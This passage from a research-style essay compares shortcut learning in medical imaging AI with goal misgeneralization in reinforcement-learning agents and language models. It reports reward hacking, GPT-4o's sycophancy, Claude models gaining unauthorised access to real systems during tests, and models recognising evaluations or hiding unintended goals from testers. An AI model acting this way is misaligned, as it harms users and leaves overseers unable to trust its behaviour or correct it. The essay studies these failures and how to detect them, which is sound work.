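The losses are small, so the network relied mostly on the anatomy. The digital removal might also have damaged the images and caused some of the loss. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, using 110 recordings of real examinations. They compared the network's outline just after the sonographer froze the image with its outline once the calipers were in place. The anatomy in the two frames was identical, but the outlines of the cervix matched with a score of only 82.4, compared with 97.0 for a network trained on images without the marks.

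Ink, calipers and drains all appear in images after a clinician has made the judgement that the software is supposed to help with. The surgeon already suspects the mole, the sonographer has already found the right view, and the doctor has already diagnosed the pneumothorax. Software that highlights organs during a live scan has to work before the sonographer places any calipers.

### Local and recurring shortcuts

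A metal token in the corner of a film is a local shortcut, since it predicts pneumonia only because of how one set of hospitals made and shared its images. A chest drain is a recurring shortcut because it accompanies pneumothorax wherever doctors treat the condition in the same way. Both can give a network a high score on internal tests, but only the local shortcut reliably fails when the network is used at another hospital.

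Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, provide the clearest evidence. They trained networks on 24,000 X-rays from Stanford and tested them on films from Stanford and from the NIH. Every test used 300 films with pneumothorax and 300 films with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. Only the share of the pneumothorax films that showed a drain changed:

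| Pneumothorax films with a drain | AUC at Stanford | AUC at NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

The networks did better on patients with drains at both Stanford and the NIH, although they had never trained on an NIH film. When all the pneumothorax patients had drains, the networks scored only 0.036 lower at the NIH than at Stanford, which is about as much as the result varied between training runs. When none of them had drains, the networks scored 0.112 lower. A developer who tested the Stanford networks on treated patients from another hospital would conclude that they transferred well.

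More training data did not remove the problem either. With 4,000 training films, the difference between patients with and without drains was 0.104 at Stanford and 0.171 at the NIH. With 24,000, it was still 0.080 and 0.156. These labels also came from written reports, so wrong labels may explain part of each difference. It is not clear that newer designs avoid the problem, since Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind in MedCLIP, a network trained on both images and medical text.

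How strongly a shortcut recurs depends on local practice and on which patients are in the dataset. Han and colleagues asked three radiologists to look for signs of treatment in X-rays from a Spanish hospital. The radiologists found signs in about 82% of the films labelled with heart insufficiency and 42% of those with fluid around the lungs, but in only 5 of 30 with pneumothorax. A network that relied on drains to detect pneumothorax would lose much of its advantage at that hospital. It would also perform poorly on untreated patients at the hospital where it was trained, so a developer could find the fault without data from elsewhere.

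Lin and colleagues sort shortcuts by origin, separating signs of treatment and diagnosis from traces of how the data were collected. Signs of treatment tend to recur across hospitals and traces of data collection tend to be local, but the hip X-rays show that the two can be mixed. The look of images from a particular scanner is local to Mount Sinai, but it is informative because the hospital sends urgent cases to particular machines, as many hospitals do.

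### The portable scanner

Portable X-ray machines are a harder case, because a portable film is a sign of a sicker patient in most hospitals, not just at Mount Sinai. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) list both chest tubes and the markers on portable films from intensive care as false cues that networks use in place of the disease, in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*. But a chest tube is usually inserted after the diagnosis, whereas staff choose a portable machine before anyone has read the film. The portable marker is therefore already present when the software analyzes the film, and it carries real information about how ill the patient is.

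Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether such a cue does harm depends on who uses the result. A system that makes the decision alone can benefit from everything in the image, including signs of how sick the patient is. But a doctor who combines the system's score with what they already know about the patient may count the same cue twice.

Suppose 5% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, or odds of 0.053, and portable X-rays are three times as common among patients with pneumonia as among those without it. A doctor who knows that a patient was X-rayed with a portable machine because they were too ill to leave bed should raise the odds to 0.158. If the lungs show a shadow that is twice as common in people with pneumonia, the odds become 0.316, a probability of 24%. But if the network's score already includes the portable machine, it raises the odds by a factor of six instead of two. A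 doctor who assumes the score reflects only the lungs counts the portable machine twice and arrives at odds of 0.947, a probability of 49%.

Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the network's score and the patient's records as independent evidence. When the records covered only facts about the patient, the formula's AUC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a single model that handled the image and the same facts together. When the records also covered the hospital's handling of the case, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. Both simulated doctors still did better than predictions from the records alone, so double counting did little harm. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it may hardly change when a probability rises from 24% to 49%.

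They favour giving the software such facts explicitly, as separate inputs, because it could then report what share of the risk came from the image and what share from the other inputs. A doctor who knew more about the patient could adjust that second share.

Using the portable cue, or even the drain, is therefore wrong only for some purposes. A hospital counting last year's pneumothorax patients from its archive can reasonably treat a drain as evidence. A cue is a poor basis for a decision if the patients who matter will lack it, or if it is the same for all the patients the software has to compare. In an intensive care unit where every film is portable, for example, the portable cue cannot help rank patients.

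Doctors miss hip fractures more often than any other diagnosis on pelvic X-rays, which is a large part of the case for having software look for them. Some of the patients whose fractures are missed will have seemed unlikely to have one, and will have been sent to an ordinary scanner with a routine order. A network that has learned to recognise urgent cases from signs of doctors' suspicion will give these patients low scores too.

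## What a misgeneralized goal is, and how far a shortcut resembles one

A hip-fracture network that has learned to recognise urgent cases produces only a score, and a doctor decides what to do with it, whereas an AI agent acts on what it has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that learned a proxy goal and pursued it competently in situations where it no longer matched the intended goal.

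### The coin and the end of the level

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising one route does not help. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

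"Go to the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, just as shape and position had both fitted every training picture of stars and moons. Placing the coin randomly separated the two goals, and doing so in only 2% of the training levels made the agent miss the coin much less often. Larger shares helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere later.

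An agent running to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so both groups measured how often it would hit an invisible one. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, the original agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent hit the coin slightly more often than chance collisions would explain, so seeing the coin may have had some effect on its behavior.

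"Go to the end" is ambiguous, because the agent might have learned to run right or to run to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it had learned to run right. But the training method also uses a second component, the critic, which steers the agent's learning by estimating how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it, so the critic had learned the wall as its proxy, while the agent had learned to run right.

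### Defining the failure

An agent that had memorised a series of moves and got stuck at the first unfamiliar obstacle would also miss the coin, but its behaviour would give no sign of a goal. Langosco and colleagues call this a failure of capability generalization. To tell it apart from goal misgeneralization, they compare two explanations of what the system did. One treats it as an "agent" that pursues some reward function R, a rule for assigning rewards. The other treats it as a "device" d that follows a fixed rule without aiming at anything. Nobody knows beforehand which reward function or which device to consider, so each gets a prior probability η. The probability of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions, is then an average over all the candidates:

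p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there, p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ). That is, the system does badly by the intended measure, but the pursuit of some reward explains its behaviour better than having no goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each reward R given the trajectory, which is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

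Langosco and colleagues tested the calculation on a small grid where the only possible goals were the squares. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system was pursuing a goal when the system reliably went to where the target used to be. The probability was the same for a system that found the target wherever it was, but only 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in large environments sensible priors are hard to choose and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. The formula makes the meaning of the term precise, but it can't be used as a detector on a large model.

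It also doesn't specify how low "low reward" is. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) suggests that the value people would get if they deployed no agent is a natural threshold for harm. A CoinRun agent that misses the coin earns nothing, which is no worse than not playing. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that fell below the threshold. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and was penalized repeatedly, even though it received the penalties as input. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which would have lost it far less reward.

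A competent agent with the wrong goal can therefore do more damage than an incompetent one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that the usual ways of fixing an agent's mistakes may make the problem worse. An agent that plans ahead normally makes fewer mistakes when it has a better model of the world, but if its goal is wrong, the better model makes it more likely to achieve that goal.

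Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view the model as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it do the task well. The definition does not require priors or reinforcement learning, nor does it require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

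One of their examples involves no rewards. They gave Gopher, a large language model, ten sample dialogues about expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown values, which the model had to get from the user. When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, the model output "What's 6?" before the answer. All ten samples were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking something before answering.

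### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

In all these cases the reward or the examples were correct. In reward hacking, the reward itself is wrong, and the agent scores well on it while defeating its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making them right more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between the true objective and the "proxy reward" that developers use instead. This proxy reward, which developers choose, differs from a proxy goal, which the agent learns.

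Usage varies, and Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. The two are worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence. Langosco and colleagues note that a model with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the training reward once the situation changes. A developer can see this drop by measuring that reward in the new situation. Under reward hacking, the reward stays high, so further testing against it does not reveal the problem.

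*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can happen at once. The chest drain is arguably an example from radiology, because the labels on films of re-expanded lungs rewarded the network directly for finding the drain.

It can be impossible to tell a misgeneralized goal from a faulty reward without the training records. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have trained mostly on innocent questions, where "give an informative answer" matched the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, which would mean the reward was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were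 inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

### Guessing the proxy in advance

Developers could test for proxy goals much more easily if they could predict them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, this was goal misgeneralization. The result also looked like evidence that such networks learn colour more readily than shape.

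Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why. They first noticed that the software shrank each image before the agent received it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore have chosen the gem partly because it could not see the line. In a simpler maze without this fault, most agents still chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

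The explanation appears to be that computers store images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. A green line looks much the same as a yellow one to an agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green channel. An agent that relies on the red channel has little to guide it except the gem. The choice of channel was arbitrary and could differ between agents when the researchers changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the training levels. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line and differing only in their seed, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

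Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the question with a larger range of goals. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent on a second object. This gave 108 agents with different training histories, and later experiments with distracting objects brought the total to 298. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, with 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

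Nothing in the training had determined what an agent should do when faced with, say, a blue ring and a green plus sign. Brown and Young asked whether its choices were at least coherent. For each agent they gave every object a score s, and assumed that only the difference between two scores mattered:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. The scores then predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent with circular preferences could not have produced this result.

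Agents also continued to pursue features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object did not share them. When the two objects did share a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned much less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Developers also train language models in stages, so an early proxy might survive later training in them too, although these experiments cannot show that it does.

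On average, shape had more influence than colour, the reverse of the earlier maze result, but there were exceptions. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of all. The two studies used different networks, objects and image sizes, so both results can be right. But a general rule of "colour before shape", drawn from the first study, would have been wrong for most of the second.

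Brown and Young had some success predicting an agent's preferences with a small mathematical model that simulates how each stage of training shifts them. The model predicted the preferred object from the agent's training history in 79% of clear choices, or 88% if the calculation includes the chance of reaching neither object. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was about half that of a uniform guess. But the model needs the choices of many similar agents before it can predict those of a new one. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much its preferences depend on chance, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek found could be decisive.

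The developer of a large language model has a handful of comparable models instead of hundreds, and has no list of 24 objects that covers every possible proxy. A detection method that requires someone to name the proxy first will therefore miss many proxies.

### When distinguishing cases are rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out how an agent can follow a proxy goal even when its training includes some distinguishing levels. They call a level distinguishing if at least one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy goal falls more than some amount C short of the best possible result for the intended goal. The situation is dangerous when the share of distinguishing levels is close to 0 in training (α) but close to 1 after deployment (β).

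Suppose the total reward in a level always lies between 0 and 1. On the non-distinguishing levels, an agent that follows the proxy loses nothing. On the others it loses at most 1, so

average loss in training ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

In practice, training stops within a margin ε of the best possible average. If α is no greater than ε, the agent that always follows the proxy is an acceptable result of training, even though it can fall short by more than βC after deployment. If 1% of levels contain distinguishing cases, training that gets within 0.02 of the best possible average can still produce this agent. For the same reason, training did not correct the classifier that read only the lettering when the two rules disagreed on 2 films in 100. The theorem shows that this failure is possible but does not estimate its likelihood.

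The experiments tested how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needs:

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general figure.

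The proposed remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible total reward minus the reward the agent gets. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and makes the agent train on them. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps moving the cheese. If training brings the greatest regret within ε of its minimum, the agent will be within ε of the best possible result after deployment, whatever the mixture of levels.

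Real adversaries fell short of this guarantee but still helped. In the task with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when only 1% of the levels were distinguishing. When no levels were distinguishing, a method succeeded only if its adversary could edit ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. In the task with keys and chests, one adversary did worse than ordinary training. It had to use the agent's past attempts to estimate the best possible result, and the agent had rarely done well on the distinguishing levels.

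This method can find distinguishing cases without the developer naming the proxy beforehand. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that it relies on the assumptions that the developer can run the agent in a wide range of situations and that the reward is reliable even in the rare ones.

### The analogy as an argument

The case for applying radiology's methods to proxy goals can be set out in four steps:

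1. Training can leave the intended rule and another rule tied.
2. The learner may settle on whichever is easier to learn.
3. Only a distinguishing case can separate the two by behaviour.
4. Methods that find distinguishing cases in radiology should therefore help to find proxy goals.

The first step describes CoinRun exactly, but it understates the problem in much of radiology. In the pneumonia study, the shortcut and the intended rule did not fit the training data equally well. Knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis beyond what the lungs showed, so training favoured the shortcut. A flawed reward can favour a proxy goal in the same way.

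An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the two goals are not exactly tied in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, in games of 25 steps. It could pick up shields for protection, but only apples earned a reward. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. The training had contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, but an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in short games.

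The second step is hard to use because we often learn only afterwards which rule was easier. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. They then tested the models on new problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B got 82% right after ordinary training. After the training in which A was always correct, it got 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. Some of the larger Qwen2.5 models could have learned the same easy rule of always choosing A, but did not.

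Greater competence does not always protect a model either. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents on tasks where superficial cues in the prompt were correlated with particular tools, such as web search. The agents' unnecessary use of those tools rose by up to 39%, but only after they had learned to use them reliably. The second step therefore describes what may happen without establishing how often it does. Shah and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, many of which they designed to produce the failure.

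The third step is true almost by definition, but a distinguishing case separates only rules that give different results in that case. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not seeking the coin, but a test with a passable wall was needed to show that it was not seeking the wall either.

Such cases are still needed even when we can read a model's written reasoning. Mishra and colleagues found that their models sometimes worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. For Qwen2.5-3B, this happened on 66% of the test problems according to another language model that judged the reasoning, and on 19% according to a simple search for the right number. The measures differ a great deal, but either would be a useful warning. However, the contradiction is visible only when A is wrong, and on the training problems the correct reasoning and the habit of choosing A led to the same letter.

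A model that does well on one set of distinguishing cases may still do poorly on another. Further training on shuffled problems repaired many of the models on mathematics, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models given this training still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions about other subjects.

### Objections to the fourth step

A classifier has no goal, but Shah and colleagues in effect argue that goal misgeneralization does not require an inner one. They list the pneumonia study as a case in which "detect hospital" replaced "detect pneumonia". This stretches their own definition, which requires the model to be capable of the intended task, because the only capability they list for the pneumonia classifier is detecting image features. Langosco and colleagues regard failures of capability and of goal as hard to separate in classifiers. The two can sometimes be separated, as when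 correcting the scores of the collapsed-lung network revealed an ability that the drain had hidden. Whether a shortcut counts as a goal matters little for detection, because a tester who moves the coin and one who changes the hospital both compare outputs.

A more serious difference is that agents act over many steps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. The agent's actions also change the situations it meets. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. While the agent was still unskilled, it had to get better at cutting trees whether the goal was to cut as fast as possible or to cut sustainably. The two goals required different behavior only once the agent was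 good enough to clear the forest, which it then usually did. A fixed collection of X-rays, by contrast, does not change as the classifier improves.

Longer behaviour gives a tester more evidence about a goal. A route through a maze, for example, reveals more than a single label does. But the tester has to judge the route as a whole. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that methods for grading individual steps have been validated mainly in mathematics, and that nobody has shown they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

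Someone also has to decide what the right answer was. The X-rays from Indiana came with labels, but when an agent meets an unfamiliar situation, nobody may have settled what it should do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that rewards may be wrong in such cases. Some comparisons don't require a known right answer. Mishra and colleagues offered their models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The most affected model chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B, which shows that the option's position determined the choice. This was a single prompt, however, and it helped that the position of an answer is plainly irrelevant, whereas people may disagree about whether a cue like the portable X-ray machine should count.

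Behavioural tests alone cannot answer the fourth objection well. An X-ray classifier treats a test film like any other, but a capable model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Shah and colleagues imagine a model that has an unintended goal and knows that its developers may shut it down if it behaves badly. In training it would act exactly as the intended model would. A distinguishing case cannot expose the unintended goal if the model recognises the case as a test. The analogy holds for proxies that a model has no reason to hide, such as a habit of choosing option A, but it is weakest for the most dangerous goals. Shah and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal computation, though they add that a model might learn to deceive those methods too.

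Finally, some philosophers doubt that the concept of a goal applies to such systems at all. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from a model's internal states. One of their reasons is that goals can always be made more specific. For example, it is hard to find a general way to distinguish a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin. The same difficulty arose in distinguishing the goals of reaching the coin, reaching the wall and running right, and no finite set of tests removes it completely.

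But a developer can reject the intended goal as an explanation without knowing which other goal is correct, as the test with the moved coin showed. Brown and Young found coherent preferences in small networks in mazes, but whether language models have goals stable enough to be worth identifying is a separate question. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers some evidence from a language model navigating a grid. The model's internal activity contained a rough map of its position and the target's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. However, the researchers already knew which target to look for.

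## External validation: testing on data from elsewhere

Testing a pneumonia classifier on films from Indiana and moving the coin in CoinRun are versions of the same check. Both put a trained system in a setting where a correlation from training may no longer hold, and compare its score there with its score in the original setting. External validation helped expose the hospital shortcut in the pneumonia study and the source shortcut in the COVID-19 classifiers. But testing at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the link between the shortcut and the disease is different there.

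### Three hospitals

Suppose a classifier for collapsed lungs flags every X-ray that shows a chest drain and no others. At the first hospital, where engineers trained it, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, as do 5% of other patients, who need one for another reason. A second hospital has the same percentages. At a third, doctors take most X-rays before treatment, so only 20% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain.

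Let p be the share of patients with a collapsed lung who have a drain, and q the share of other patients who do. A random patient with a collapsed lung scores higher than a random patient without one with probability p(1 − q). They tie with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and ties count half, so

AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

| Hospital | Collapsed lung, with drain | Other patients, with drain | Sensitivity | AUC |
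|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (training) | 80% | 5% | 80% | 0.875 |
| Second | 80% | 5% | 80% | 0.875 |
| Third | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.575 |

The second hospital may be in another country, with different scanners and doctors, and the developer could truthfully report that the classifier had passed external validation, even though the formula for its AUC includes nothing about the lungs. At a hospital that inserts drains in 90% of its patients before the X-ray, the AUC would be 0.925, and the classifier would seem to perform better than it did at the first hospital. Shortcuts that recur across hospitals, such as drains, are therefore much harder to catch through external validation than shortcuts specific to one hospital.

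Testing at ten hospitals like the second would reveal no more than testing at one. A developer who suspects that the model relies on chest drains should look for a hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment, when the drains are not yet in place. Without a specific suspicion, a developer can only choose hospitals that differ from the first in as many ways as possible, and may still miss the difference that would expose the shortcut.

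A lower score at the new hospital is not proof of a shortcut either. Imagine another classifier that really does examine the lungs. Its AUC is 0.95 for large collapses and 0.65 for small ones. Three quarters of the collapses at its home hospital are large, so its overall AUC is 0.875, the same as that of the drain detector. At a hospital where three quarters are small, it falls to

0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.725

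Wrong labels at the new hospital could lower the score too, as they may have done for the NIH films without drains. In practice the patients, labels and shortcuts usually all change together, so a drop is a reason to investigate, but the developer can't identify the cause from the drop alone.

*A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* notes that a model's performance can degrade over time even at a single site because of new scanner software, imaging protocols, working practices and patients.

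### Whether fairness carries over

A classifier can keep its overall score at a new hospital but lose another property its developers had worked to give it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that use a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut. Its main measure was the fairness gap, the difference between two groups of patients in how often the network misses disease. The gap between the youngest adults and the oldest patients could reach 30 percentage points.

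The researchers trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the patient attribute, the training method and the settings. Several of the methods were meant to remove demographic shortcuts, and on the Boston data they shrank the gaps while keeping the AUC about the same. They then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

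For every combination of diagnosis and attribute, networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive correlation below 0.5.

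Yang and colleagues trained one network on films from Stanford to pick out X-rays with no sign of disease. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly cleared sick men and sick women were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. On the Boston films the difference was 3.2 points, because the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and by only 0.8 for men. The network's weights were the same in both places, so its fairness at Stanford had depended partly on the patients and films there.

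The researchers also asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a network that will be fair at others. Across 42 combinations of outside collection, diagnosis and attribute, picking the network whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's group worked better on average than picking the one with the smallest gap at the developer's own hospital. Information can be present in a network's features without affecting its answers, as the brain-scan experiment showed and Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But they also found that networks that encoded age more strongly had larger age gaps, and that a training method that removed demographic information gave the smallest average gaps on outside data.

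The results on race are based on less evidence than the other results, because only the Boston and Stanford collections record it. Using such an attribute is not always a mistake, since sex, for example, causes real differences in breast cancer risk.

A developer who trains an unwanted behavior out of a language model, and confirms on the company's own tests that it is gone, is in the same position as the team that closed the gap in Boston. The result is real, but it may hold only on those tests.

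### Another hospital for a language model

In radiology, data from elsewhere can simply mean films from another hospital, and engineers know whether that hospital's films were in the training data. It is much harder to say what counts as elsewhere for a language model that has trained on trillions of words and that people use for almost anything.

New tasks are one possible equivalent of data from elsewhere. Models that further training had apparently stopped from habitually choosing option A still did so when the questions were about subjects other than mathematics. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to a real job. It tested whether models follow their intended goals when working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and confirmed no cases of sabotage. But evaluators have to think of each new task, and a proxy goal may matter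 most in a situation they did not anticipate.

Users create such situations on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that turned out to be too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed.

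OpenAI's standard test sets, which cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, generally gave good results. An A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users, did too. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update.

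OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The release was therefore an external validation on a very large scale, and users bore the consequences of the model's faults.

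The A/B test failed even though it used outside data, from real people asking their own questions. The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test judged the result by the same ratings, along with users' preferences between replies and how much they used the product. If people tend to approve of flattery, then flattery raises both the reward in training and the score in the test. The A/B test was like the second hospital, where as many patients had drains as at the first. The testers who sensed a problem probably did so because they were applying a different standard.

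OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, each beneficial-looking on its own, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. That makes the episode closer to a faulty reward than to goal misgeneralization. In either case, testing on new data helps little if the measure of success still favours the proxy.

### Tests made from real conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer can get part of the benefit of real use by testing it on past conversations between users and an earlier model. The developer removes personal details, cuts each conversation off just before one of the old model's replies, and has the new model write that reply instead. People or another model then grade the new replies for unwanted behaviour. Nobody has to invent the situations, and each kind appears about as often as it did in real use.

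However, a sample of ordinary conversations can miss rare failures. If a model does something harmful in one reply out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of including a harmful one. A developer who finds no harmful replies in 1,000 can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If 500 million people each received one reply a week, a rate of 0.3% would mean 1.5 million harmful replies a week.

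The grader also has to check for the right problem. Replaying old conversations through the April 2025 update would have produced plenty of sycophantic replies, but a grader checking for factual errors or dangerous instructions might have passed them. Old conversations also reflect only how people used the model in the past. OpenAI admitted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

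Agents are harder to test this way. A developer needs only the text to replay a chat, but an agent repairing a company's software also uses files, passwords and websites. These will have changed by the time of the test, so the developer has to simulate them, and the simulation may contain clues that it isn't real.

Developers can also search records of what their models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such search. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It had overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, mostly from testing, training and internal work, and had Claude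 review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. It found no further incidents as severe, though such a search can only find incidents in the records it covers.

In all four incidents, the instructions had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

### When the model suspects a test

The network in the pneumonia study adjusted its estimates to each hospital's patients whether or not anyone was testing it, so a test at one hospital showed how it would perform there. Evaluation awareness removes that assurance for a language model. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a tester can keep building new scenarios and never observe how it behaves when it believes the work is real.

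Suspicion of being tested is now common among AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. One of AISI's pre-release tests involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

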